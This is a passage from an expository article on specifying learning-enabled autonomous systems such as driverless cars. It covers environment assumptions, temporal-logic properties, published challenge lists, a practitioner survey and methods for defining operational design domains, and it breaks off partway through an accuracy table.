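# Specification problems for learning-enabled autonomous systems: underspecified environments and non-deterministic behaviour

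## What a specification is and what machine learning changes

A specification states what a system must do, precisely enough that people can judge the system's behaviour against it. Engineers write specifications for lifts, aircraft and banking software, and use them to divide up work and decide what to test. In some safety-critical projects, they also prove mathematically that a design meets its specification.

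A learning-enabled autonomous system acts with little or no human supervision and has at least one component produced by machine learning. Driverless cars are the best-known example; drones and mobile robots are others. Engineers often cannot write a specification for such a system that is complete, precise and checkable. Researchers have listed many reasons, and the two main ones are that nobody can fully describe a city street and that the same car may behave differently on two runs that looked alike. To see why learning makes matters worse, we need to know what a specification does for ordinary software.

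In a driverless car that brakes for pedestrians, a camera might feed images to a learned pedestrian detector, and hand-written software might decide when to brake. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, a small braking system of this kind that they built in a driving simulator and published with its safety documentation. SMIRK only assists a human driver, who can still brake if it misses a pedestrian. A driverless car has no driver to do this, so its safety depends more on its specification.

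### Requirement, assumption and specification

Much of the vocabulary comes from a series of papers that the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave wrote in the 1990s. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates the machine, which developers build, from the environment, the part of the world in which they install it. A requirement is a condition that people want to hold in the environment, and Zave also writes that requirements concern only the environment. For an emergency brake, the requirement is that the car doesn't hit people, not that a signal appears on a wire.

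The machine touches that environment at only a few points, which Jackson calls shared phenomena. For the car they are the camera image, the radar readings and the brake signal. The pedestrian's actual position is not among them. Jackson therefore uses "specification" in a narrow sense: a condition on the shared phenomena alone, which a programmer can implement without knowing anything further about roads or people. An environment assumption fills the gap. It is a condition on the surroundings that the system relies on and does not bring about itself. The three fit together in one line:

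E, S ⊢ R

Here E is the set of assumptions, S is the specification, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S. If the deduction needs another fact about the environment, Jackson requires that fact to be included in E.

Suppose the car is travelling at 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second), the highest speed for which Borg and colleagues designed SMIRK, and a pedestrian is standing in its lane. A simple version of the argument follows.

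1. (R) The car does not strike the pedestrian.
2. (S) Whenever the radar readings give a time to collision under 4 seconds and the camera image shows a pedestrian, the machine sends the full-brake signal within half a second and holds it until the car stops.
3. (E1) The radar reports the pedestrian's distance and relative speed correctly.
4. (E2) The camera image shows any pedestrian who stands within 80 metres ahead.
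5. (E3) The full-brake signal slows the car by at least 7 metres per second every second.
6. (E4) The pedestrian stays put.

At 19.4 metres per second, 4 seconds is 78 metres of road. The car covers about 10 metres before the brakes act. It then needs v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration, and that comes to 27 metres. It halts with about 41 metres to spare, so R follows. (The delay and the braking rate are round figures for illustration. The speed, the 4 seconds and the 80 metres are SMIRK's.)

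If the road is icy, the car loses only 2 metres per second of speed every second. Its stopping distance after the delay rises to about 95 metres, and it reaches the pedestrian at roughly 37 km/h. The software has done exactly what S requires, but E3 was false.

Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, calls such a deduction a satisfaction argument and shows how a valid one can mislead if it rests on a false assumption. For example, an automatic handbrake might release when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver wants to start. But the air conditioner also speeds up the motor on a hot day. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a serious incident at Warsaw airport may have had a similar cause. The braking logic of an Airbus A320 perhaps rested on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the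 tyres skim over water.

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the system's design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. It registered that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and its design ruled out emergency braking that could soften a crash but not prevent it. Leaving out jaywalkers was a mistake in E, while ruling out this braking was a mistake in S. Under SMIRK's documentation, by contrast, the car should still slow down if a collision is inevitable. The NTSB also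 blamed the distracted safety operator, the company's weak safety culture and its decision to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

### The verification question

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) put the question of whether a system meets its specification in a standard form. Given a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a property P (which they write Φ), does S satisfy P in E? A verifier is a program that answers this question. It returns yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, typically with a counterexample, which is a trace (a sequence of states in one run of the system) in which P fails. S here refers to the running system, rather than to a text as in Jackson's line.

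A verifier's "yes" is only as reliable as the model of the environment E and the property P. If the engineers' model of E contains pedestrians only at crossings, the verifier may correctly prove that the car never hits anyone in that model, but the proof doesn't cover a person who steps out between two crossings. A badly chosen P can also make the result misleading. If P is "whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, the car brakes within half a second", a car whose detector never reports anyone satisfies P even when there are pedestrians in the road.

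Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, states that verification has to assume E and P are correct, though engineers may revise them after attempting a proof. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft. Researchers had translated three short passages of the Rules of the Air, a document of some 15,000 words, into logic and checked a model of the aircraft against them. The result depended on whether the translation kept the meaning of the English and whether the model matched the real aircraft, and the check could not establish either.

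People often confuse two kinds of difficulty. In a verification problem, E and P are right but nobody can work out the answer. In a specification problem, nobody can write down the right E or P. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the difficulty would remain if the verifier had unlimited computing power. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, face both. Their braking car has a camera, and for colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible inputs. This is a verification problem, because a verifier with unlimited computing power could check them all. They also note that researchers have no agreed definition of correctness for a learned component. More computing power would not solve that, because somebody would still have to decide the right answer for each image.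 The distinction is not always clear, since engineers sometimes leave something out of E only because their tools could not handle it.

### Temporal logic, safety and liveness

To put P to a verifier, engineers need a formal language. The usual choice is temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two that matter most are □, "always", and ◇, "eventually". Three short formulas cover a good deal of what people want from a car:

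- □ (distance ≥ 5 m). *At every moment of the run, the nearest object is at least 5 metres away.*
- ◇ (at destination). *At some moment, now or later, the car is at its destination.*
- □ (stop signal → ◇ stopped). *At every moment, if there is a stop signal, then at that moment or later the car is standing still.*

A trace either satisfies such a formula or violates it, and a system satisfies the formula if every trace it can produce does.

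The formulas are precise, but they can still be wrong. A car that runs through a stop signal and parks an hour later satisfies the third one. Versions of temporal logic with clock time can fix this with a formula such as □ (stop signal → ◇[0,2] stopped), which requires the car to stop within two seconds. The first formula is false as soon as a pedestrian walks up to a stationary car. Seshia and colleagues avoid this in their own example by applying the minimum distance only while the vehicle is moving. Even then, somebody can step off the kerb 2 metres ahead of a moving car, too close for any brake to prevent a violation. The formula can hold only if we assume that nobody does this, so an apparent flaw in P becomes a question about E.

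Signal temporal logic, the version Dreossi and colleagues use, also gives each trace a number. For "always at least 5 metres", the number is the smallest value of distance minus 5 during the run. A run scores 0.8 if its closest approach was 5.8 metres and −0.4 if it was 4.6 metres. A program that searches for failures can use these scores to distinguish near misses from comfortable passes and search towards the near misses.

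The first formula is a safety property, which states that nothing bad ever happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing that comes later can undo it. The second is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. No finite recording can refute it, since the good thing might still be to come. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property in this technical sense, because a recording that runs past the deadline shows whether the good thing happened in time. Industry uses "safety" more broadly. As Sogokon and colleagues observe, a safety-critical requirement may well demand that a system reach some state, or reach it in time.

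Engineers need both kinds because a car that never leaves the garage would meet a requirement to keep its distance from others, but it would be useless. SMIRK's main requirement guards against a milder version of this problem by stating that the system must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues treat braking for a "ghost" as a hazard that can kill and that the driver has no chance to counteract.

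### What a learned component changes

SMIRK combines hand-written and learned components. A programmer wrote the code that calculates time to collision from the radar readings. Its inputs, such as distance and relative speed, are also named in the specification, so a reviewer can compare the code with the specification. The pedestrian detector is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many numerical settings, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Borg and colleagues generated their examples in the simulator, with eight human figures crossing the road or walking along it at various speeds and distances. They trained the detector on three of the figures and kept the others, including the only child, for testing.

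The specification in the argument above contained the words "the camera image shows a pedestrian", which Jackson's scheme does not allow. In that scheme, a specification has to come down to instructions of the form "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t", where the history of the shared phenomena alone settles whether c is true. Here the shared phenomenon is the detector's input, an image of 752 by 480 pixels, or 360,960 in total. Engineers train a detector instead of programming one because nobody can write the condition on those pixels that holds exactly when they depict a pedestrian.

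The targets for SMIRK's pedestrian detector are a different sort of statement. When the radar gives a time to collision under 4 seconds, the detector must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, and must miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. These targets are precise and testable, so they are a specification in the everyday sense. But in Jackson's terms they are requirements, because whether the detector meets them depends on where the pedestrians really are, which a tester has to learn from somewhere other than the image. Nor can anyone deduce from these targets that the car strikes no one, because a detector that misses one pedestrian in twenty still meets the 7% limit. At most, one can hope to derive that the car seldom strikes anyone.

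The word "pedestrian" is also hard to define. Jackson accepts that any rule for applying a word to the physical world will meet hard cases, and advises developers to build on terms that people can recognise reliably. A description of an airline, for example, should start from planes, take-offs and landings rather than "flight", because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as one. Developers specifying a pedestrian detector cannot follow this advice, because the component's whole job is to recognise pedestrians. Borg and colleagues limit the term to people who are upright, which excludes anyone sitting or lying on the road and still leaves hard cases such as the woman in Tempe, who was upright but pushing a bicycle.

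Ordinary specifications also have gaps. With hand-written code, though, somebody wrote the line that determines what the program does in a case the specification left out, and a colleague can read that line and object. Nobody wrote the function that a trained network computes. Wing compares such a network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no human would be likely to write. SMIRK's detector will return some answer for a person lying in the road, but that answer will be a by-product of fitting the network to pictures of people on their feet. The training examples therefore partly specify the network's behaviour, whether or not anyone chose them for that purpose.

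Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding much of this by specifying the whole car and leaving the learned component without an exact specification. "Keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" does not mention a detector. To check such a property, Dreossi and colleagues analyse the braking system twice, once as if its detector were always right and once as if it were always wrong. Where the outcome differs, the detector matters, so they look there for images that it misclassifies and check whether the mistake leads to a violation. This spares engineers from defining a correct answer for every possible image, and most of the detector's errors may turn out to be harmless. The method still needs human judgement, because it relies on test images whose correct label is easy to infer. E also has to cover more, since it must now include everything on the road that could affect the distance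 or the camera image. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can even list all the variables such a model would need.

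## The problems usually raised and what would show that one is unsolved

Seshia and colleagues list five challenges in verifying AI-based systems, opening with the example of rush-hour traffic. Other groups have since published their own lists, and the lists overlap a good deal. How strongly the overlap suggests that the problems are unsolved depends on how each group arrived at its list.

### Five lists of problems

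Seshia and colleagues derived three of their five challenges from the verification question, because engineers have trouble supplying E, P and the model of S for systems that learn. The other two challenges are to build programs powerful enough to train, test and verify such systems, and to find design methods that make a system correct as engineers build it. Only the challenges about E and P are specification problems in the sense used above. The list grew out of a 2016 white paper for a workshop on the safety and control of AI, and their 2020 revision still lists five challenges.

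Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, list ten challenges. These come from a September 2021 workshop at a meeting of a British research programme on trustworthy autonomous systems. The programme had six focus areas, including resilience, security and regulation, and the speaker for each area identified a challenge in it. The other four challenges do not belong to any single area. The list therefore reflects the programme's structure. Besides incomplete specifications and conflicting requirements, it covers how to specify human behaviour, how to explain decisions and what security means socially. Abeywickrama and colleagues add that many of these challenges also affect ordinary safety-critical software, though uncertain environments make them worse for autonomous systems.

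The US National Academies asked an expert committee, among other things, what it means for a system that relies on machine learning to be correct. The committee's report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), describes ten difficulties in its chapter on engineering. Several concern the operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions for which engineers design a system. In what the committee calls an open world, a car will meet new kinds of vehicle even inside its ODD. To detect that it is leaving its ODD, for example because fog is coming down, the car may rely on a learned component that itself makes mistakes. The committee also writes that training examples take the place of a written specification for a learned component. These examples will always be an incomplete specification because nobody can collect one for every input.

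*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-day workshop that 30 people attended in June 2024. The participants drew on 11 case studies, including an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes, a hospital triage assistant and a fire-fighting drone. The challenges they identified include environments that are hard to model, learned components with no explicit meaning that an engineer could check, and the gap between simulation and hardware. However, Farrell and colleagues class machine learning as "not central" in eight of the 11 cases, so the workshop is better evidence about autonomy than about learning.

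The newest list, from October 2026, concerns systems that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and similar products. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) name four challenges, based partly on a research seminar. The first is a "specification bottleneck". Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and experts' knowledge, and a phrase such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context. The other three are ensuring that the objects and relations a system reasons about match the physical world, combining evidence about the system's parts into a claim about the whole, and keeping a certificate valid while the system changes.

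Three problems appear in all five lists: an environment that nobody can fully describe, learned components for which nobody can write down the right answer, and systems or surroundings that change after approval. Vague or conflicting requirements are prominent only in the lists by Abeywickrama, Farrell and Zheng and their colleagues. Non-determinism, where the same described state and input can lead to more than one behaviour, is not a separate challenge in any of the lists. Seshia and colleagues mention random variation as one reason why neural networks are hard to model, and Zheng and colleagues treat it as a basic fact about foundation models.

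Agreement among five groups would count for more if they had worked independently. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University attended the 2024 workshop and is an author of the October 2026 paper. Zheng and colleagues describe their approach as consistent with "verified AI", which is what Seshia and colleagues call their agenda. Farrell and colleagues expect their workshop to lead to project proposals, and people who apply for research money have a reason to call a problem open, though they are also the people most likely to know if somebody had solved it. Farrell and colleagues write that techniques well known to academics can already tackle some of the challenges but have not caught on in practice, while other challenges remain unresolved, so a problem's place on the list does not show which kind it is.

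### Unsolved for which system, where and to what standard

The claim "environment modelling is an open problem" is too vague to test. A testable version would specify the class of system, its operating domain, the level of assurance required and the assumptions allowed. A change in any of these can change whether the problem is solved.

Whether a specification problem is unsolved depends partly on the domain and the class of system. Farrell and colleagues find the clearest successes among robots in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit the surroundings, the tasks and the contact with people. Engineers can describe those environments well enough to build a reliable robot. Zheng and colleagues report that researchers have verified safety properties of a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle. Safety properties can therefore be proved for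 some systems with learned components, but this proof does not cover a detector that has to recognise pedestrians in camera images.

Whether SMIRK's pedestrian detector has an adequate specification depends on the level of assurance required. Its accuracy targets may be enough for someone who wants a measured success rate, but not for someone who wants proof that the car won't hit anyone.

Assumptions are the easiest of the four to overlook. Engineers can estimate how well a component notices unfamiliar objects by leaving some kinds of object out of training and testing it on those. The estimate is good if these objects are representative of the unfamiliar ones the system will meet later, but the National Academies point out that nobody can test this assumption before deployment. Unless engineers accept it, they can't tell how accurate the estimate is.

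A complete claim might read: "For driverless cars on public city streets, no known method produces a list of environment assumptions from which engineers can show that the cars will kill fewer people than human drivers do, unless they also assume that future traffic will resemble past traffic." This may be false, but people who disagree about it can look for evidence.

### Ranking the evidence

Five kinds of evidence come up in disagreements over whether a problem is unsolved. From strongest to weakest, the evidence that nobody can yet solve it is an impossibility result, failure of the best available method on a fair test, field failures that investigators trace to the specification, the lack of an accepted method in standards, and expert opinion. The order changes for the claim that a problem matters in practice, where a fatal road crash is stronger evidence than any impossibility result.

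An impossibility result is a proof that no method can succeed under stated assumptions. For example, if E allows a pedestrian to step off the kerb just ahead of a moving car, no software can guarantee that the car strikes no one. An error in the proof would refute such a result, but people more often avoid it by changing the assumptions, such as by ruling out pedestrians who step out within the car's stopping distance. The theorem is still correct but no longer applies, and the remaining dispute is whether the new assumption is true of the street.

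Some arguments resemble impossibility results but are not proofs. The National Academies call the idea of collecting novel inputs paradoxical, because engineers who find one will usually train the network on it, which makes it no longer novel. This is a good reason to expect trouble with novelty detectors, but it does not prove that every set of objects held back from training must be a poor guide to future ones.

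A test is fair if its designers fix the conditions and the pass mark in advance, draw the cases from the domain the claim covers and include the best known method. In a 2025 report, the National Academies cite RobustBench, a public benchmark of how often image classifiers stay correct when an adversary slightly alters the image. At the time of the report, researchers had not got much beyond 70%. This is strong evidence of an unsolved problem, but hardly of a specification problem, because the classifiers fall short even though the benchmark defines success exactly. Competitions between verification tools have a similar limitation. The organisers supply the property to be proved, so a tool's failure doesn't show how hard that property was to write.

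One fair test of a method for writing specifications would be to have several teams independently write the environment assumptions for the same delivery robot, then have a referee count how many of the following year's incidents each team had allowed for. The National Academies propose using independent teams, and regard agreement between them as an important sign that requirements are valid. But teams with the same training might agree because they had overlooked the same things, so the incident count is needed too. If a later method passed the test, or somebody showed that the test was unfair, earlier failures would no longer support the claim that the problem is unsolved. Few such tests exist. Farrell and colleagues complain of a lack of shared benchmarks and include a curated set of case studies among their goals for the next ten years.

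Field failures can show that a specification was wrong and what harm resulted, but not that developers were unable to write a better one. Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, but jaywalking is well known and the engineers could have allowed for it. The evidence is stronger if capable developers keep failing in the same way after a warning. The closed-lane incidents and school-bus recall at Waymo, the robotaxi company, may be examples. A failure is not evidence of a specification problem if investigators find that the written specification covered the case and the software didn't follow it. The evidence is also much weaker if other developers had already dealt with the same situation.

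Standards record what an industry and its regulators have agreed to accept. Farrell and colleagues judge existing standards poorly suited to systems that adapt, learn and work in open environments. But committees are slow, so engineers may use a method successfully for years before a standard mentions it. Refuting this kind of evidence would require a standard that sets out a method, rather than leaving it to the developer, and a regulator who accepts the results. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the National Academies hold up as a good example, calls for a safety case in which evidence and reasoning support every claim, but this gives little help to a developer who cannot describe a city street.

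Expert opinion comes last because a single working method would refute it. All five lists are expert opinion, whatever other evidence they cite. Opinion is still useful for deciding where to look, and more useful when experts make claims that others can check. Farrell and colleagues, for example, predict that languages for specifying what each component assumes and guarantees are 10 to 20 years away. If engineers were routinely using such a language by 2030, that forecast would have been too pessimistic.

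### A test for the cause of a failure

Before counting a field failure as evidence that a specification problem is unsolved, an investigator has to know whether the specification was to blame. If a perfect implementation of the written specification would have prevented the failure, the fault lies in the implementation. Otherwise, Jackson's E, S ⊢ R helps locate the fault. The investigator checks whether every assumption behind the design held, including any that nobody wrote down, and whether meeting R would have ruled out the harm. If both answers are yes, the deduction from E and S to R was mistaken. The National Academies draw a similar distinction between verification, which checks whether engineers built the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system.

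In the first of three invented cases, a delivery drone has instructions to descend whenever its camera image shows an empty landing pad. Somebody has strung a wire across the garden, too thin for the camera to pick up. The image does show an empty pad, so even a drone with a flawless detector would descend and hit the wire. The cause is a missing assumption, because the designers relied on the camera to reveal anything in the drone's path but never wrote that down.

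Suppose a hospital robot is required never to touch a person. Under its specification, it stops whenever someone comes within a metre. When staff rush a patient's bed down a narrow corridor, the robot stops in front of them and the bed cannot get past. The software worked, the assumptions held and the robot touched no one, but the requirement was wrong because it left out keeping the corridor clear.

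Finally, a specification might require a robot lawnmower to stop its blades whenever the camera image shows an animal within 3 metres. If the learned detector mistakes a hedgehog in plain view within that distance for a heap of leaves, the blades keep turning. A perfect implementation would stop them, so the fault is in the implementation, even though a better detector may be hard to train.

The verdict on the lawnmower depends on which text counts as the specification. If the manufacturer had asked only for a detector that finds 95% of animals, a perfect implementation could still have missed the hedgehog. If the training images are the specification, as the National Academies suggest, and none of them shows a hedgehog, the fault lies in an incomplete specification. An investigator should therefore settle on the text before asking the question. Nobody can judge a single event by a success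 rate, so the text must be a rule that applies to each event, such as the one about the blades.

Real failures often have several causes, as the Tempe crash did, and the investigator then has to apply the test to each cause. Outsiders can seldom apply it because they rarely get to read a company's specification.

### What practitioners reported

The five lists mostly record researchers' views. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of practitioners as well as researchers. The anonymous online survey ran from April to June 2019, six years before this paper was published. The team recruited people through its own contacts, mailing lists, conferences and emails to more than 300 people who had written papers on autonomy, so the sample is not random. Of the 129 people who started, 110 qualified through work on autonomous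 systems or experience of model-based software engineering, in which developers design software with the help of formal models. About 40% of those who named an industry worked in space and 9% on cars.

The answers about autonomy come from a much smaller group of 38 respondents, who described 58 autonomous components. Of these respondents, 28 described one component each, so the other ten described the remaining 30, just over half of the total.

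Teams wrote requirements for these components in natural language more than twice as often as in a formal notation. This shows that formal specification was uncommon but not that it was impossible, because habit could produce the same result. For 31 components, the teams specified requirements the same way they did for the non-autonomous parts of their software.

Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues also asked how much difficulty six challenges had caused, and received answers for up to 50 components.

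| Challenge | Components with moderate or major difficulty |
|---|---|
| System complexity | 67% |
| High environment uncertainty | 57% |
| Achieving the desired level of autonomy | 40% |
| Non-deterministic algorithms | 23% |
| Lack of human trust | 15% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% |

Taken at face value, the 23% is evidence against calling non-determinism a leading problem. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on that figure, but the figure for environment uncertainty is 34 points higher, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. The headings of the five lists support the same conclusion.

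For learning-enabled systems, though, the 23% figure is much less informative. Only 12% of the components, or about seven, used machine learning, while 35% used explicit rules. Only teams whose components made random choices could have had trouble with non-deterministic algorithms. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues do not say how many such teams there were, so the 23% could be a small share of them or nearly all of them. The figure does suggest that the difficulty was not confined to machine learning, since 23% of 50 is more than 11 components, and only about seven used machine learning.

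The wording of the question also matters because it concerned algorithms, and a car may behave differently on two similar runs for other reasons. A sensor reading may be slightly off, two programs may finish in a different order, or a pedestrian may walk a little faster. Respondents who had struggled with such variation could reasonably have attributed it to environment uncertainty or complexity.

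The survey is fair evidence that in 2019, among teams mostly outside the car industry, fewer had trouble with non-deterministic algorithms than with uncertain environments, but it is poor evidence of how much variation between runs troubles developers of learning-enabled systems today. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are working on a repeat of the survey, which could provide better evidence if they ask about each source of variation separately and report the results for learned components on their own.

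## Describing the operating environment

High environment uncertainty caused trouble for 57% of the components in the 2019 survey, but the term can mean several things. Engineers describe an environment by naming variables, such as road type or rainfall, and the values each may take. Such a description can be inadequate in four ways.

- A relevant variable is missing. The description of where a car may drive sets limits on rain and temperature but doesn't mention what is lying on the road. In autumn, wet leaves lengthen the car's braking distance.
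- The range of a variable is open. The description allows standing water but gives no maximum depth, so it covers both a puddle and a flooded underpass.
- The frequency of a value is unknown. The description allows deer on rural roads, but not even its authors know whether a car will meet one every week or every ten years. A detector that misses one deer in a hundred may be good enough in the second case and not in the first.
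- A new kind of object appears inside the declared domain. The description covers city streets in daylight, with pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Then a company starts renting out electric scooters, whose riders stand like pedestrians and move as fast as cyclists.

Engineers can set a limit on an open-ended range and estimate a frequency by counting occurrences. A missing variable is harder to deal with because somebody first has to notice that it matters. Even a perfect description of today's streets will go out of date as new kinds of objects appear.

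Standing water has already caused a recall. In May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo reported to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that might be impassable (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In its reply, NHTSA (2026) notes that Waymo had no final remedy yet. Before it had a way to improve the driving, the company had narrowed the domain by tightening the weather limits on its service and updating its maps.

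### Taxonomies of driving conditions

Standards bodies publish taxonomies, which are tree-shaped lists of conditions, to help developers declare an operational design domain without forgetting anything. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sets out one for the British standards body BSI, which calls it PAS 1883. Its three main branches are scenery (things that stay in place, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car itself). Each branch divides into narrower conditions, some of which are defined by numerical ranges. Rain, for example, is light below 2.5 millimetres per hour and heavy between 7.6 and 50. A developer works through the tree and marks what the system can handle. One sample domain allows motorways but not minor roads, and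 requires at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide.

PAS 1883 contributed to ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, which keeps the same three branches. According to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), PAS 1883 now serves as guidance for applying ISO 34503. Under ISO 34503, a developer who includes a broad category also includes everything below it in the tree, and one who includes a zone also includes everything inside it that isn't explicitly excluded. For example, a company that lists only "San Francisco" has included the city's roadworks.

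A taxonomy works as a checklist to guard against missing variables. Wet leaves, for instance, come under "surface contamination" in PAS 1883, along with oil, mud and rocks.

Taxonomies are less effective at preventing open ranges. Khastgir requires anyone who sets a rainfall limit to state the averaging period and area, because a burst at the car's position can be much heavier than the average. Yet a sample domain at the end of the same document, from a trial in London's Olympic Park, allows rain of up to 10 millimetres per hour without stating either. The trial's checklist permits standing water at "small depths only", without giving a figure, and the prose version of the domain omits those words.

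A tick beside "heavy rain" also doesn't show how often heavy rain falls. Both documents let developers add attributes for new kinds of object, but only once they know about the object. ISO accepts that no practical domain will cover everything in the place where a car has to drive, so it wants the car to detect when it is leaving its domain and fall back on a safe manoeuvre.

### Domains that a program can check

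A test program can't use a domain written as a checklist for people. The industry association ASAM, whose members include carmakers and their suppliers, released a format called OpenODD in April 2025 to solve this. As ASAM (2025) explains, developers can write a domain as a spreadsheet, in a language for test scenarios or in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and can convert one form into another. In an earlier concept paper, ASAM defined what such a file means. It is a function that takes a value for every variable and returns true if the situation lies inside the domain:

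D(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) = true or false

Suppose a car may use motorways only when there is no rain. Whether it may operate on a given road then depends on both the road type and the rainfall. Khastgir points out that a table with a separate answer for each attribute may fail to capture a condition like this.

Whoever writes the file also has to choose how to treat attributes it doesn't mention. In permissive mode, the domain contains everything in the taxonomy that the file does not exclude. In restrictive mode, it contains only what the file includes. An empty file therefore lets the car go anywhere in permissive mode and nowhere in restrictive mode. ASAM counts a domain as complete if it settles every attribute in its taxonomy, and accepts that the taxonomy itself can never be complete.

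*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that translates a domain written in YAML into logical formulas. The tool passes them to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make all the formulas true at once. In the paper's example, a parking assistant's domain requires a space that is on a curve and more than 12 metres long. It rules out puddles or snow if the space is on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. Z3 finds no solution for a 13-metre space on the snow-covered shoulder of a curve, so that situation is outside the domain.

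The example supplies a value for every variable. If the car had no reading for the surface, Z3 could set it to dry, and the same snowy shoulder would count as inside the domain. To be safe, engineers would instead have to use the solver to check whether any possible surface puts the situation outside the domain.

Rafie and colleagues ran 145 tests that compared the tool's translations with the expected ones. They also timed the tool on up to 5,000 situations, using both a small domain and one with 1,000 variables. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

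*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents the ISO 34503 taxonomy as a template in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. The template gives each attribute a type and, where it makes sense, a range. In one example, the speed limit may not exceed 30, and when the researchers entered 31, Pkl rejected the file and identified the broken rule. The template stores the limit without a unit, so Pkl cannot check whether it is in kilometres or miles per hour. The direction of travel has no default, so whoever fills in the template must choose left or right. Lane width defaults to 2.7 metres. Defaults save work, but someone reading the finished file cannot tell whether an engineer measured the width or nobody considered it. Skoglund and colleagues judged the template against eight criteria of their own, found that it met five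 fully and three partly, and call it a proof of concept.

These tests are good evidence that software can translate a domain and catch contradictions and out-of-range values quickly. None of them compares a domain with an actual road, so a file that leaves out a road condition such as wet leaves would pass them all.

### Domains built from recorded data

If experts cannot list the conditions a system will meet, records of past operation might supply them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose a way to do this. They treat each recorded situation as a point whose coordinates are variables such as altitude and speed. Around every recorded point they place a kernel, a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. For a new situation x, they combine the values α₁(x),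 α₂(x) and so on of all N kernels into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the others almost nothing, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The situation belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, Christensen and colleagues hold back some of the recorded points and choose a value that should exclude at most a stated share of such points, for example 10%. If they also have points that they know lie outside the domain, the program shrinks the most influential kernels until each of those points scores below a fixed limit.

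A simpler method is to draw the tightest convex boundary around the data, but this also encloses any holes, such as combinations of speed and altitude that no aircraft can fly. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after removing one region. The convex boundary wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region, and the kernels accepted 4%. When the program also received points from the region, marked as outside, the kernels' figure fell to 0.6%.

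The main test used two versions of the system, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. Engineers already knew the correct domain for each, so the results could be checked against it. The method built its domains from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one. More than 99% of the test points that fell inside these domains were also inside the correct ones, whereas accepting every point would have given 79% (vertical) and 74% (horizontal). But at the threshold set for 10% exclusions, the domains included only 59% and 46% of the test points that belonged inside, because the records did not cover large parts of the correct domains. An operator who relied on these domains would ground the system in about half the conditions it was built for.

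The method closes open ranges by drawing the boundary where the data stop. It cannot supply a missing variable, because somebody has to decide which variables to record. The program deliberately merges repeated records of the same situation before placing the kernels, so a situation that occurred a thousand times has no more influence on the boundary than one that occurred once. Christensen and colleagues point out that conditions that appear often in the data are not necessarily safe. If a fleet of cars had often driven through closed lanes without a crash, and nobody had marked those records as outside the domain, a domain built from the fleet's logs would include closed lanes.

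### Domains with probabilities attached

Developers who promise a success rate need to know how often each kind of input occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, demonstrates this with a program that labels pictures as cats or dogs. It labels 95% of cats and 85% of dogs correctly, and its developer has promised a German customer 90% overall. The customer hires two testers, who each choose 1,000 pictures.

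| Pictures | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
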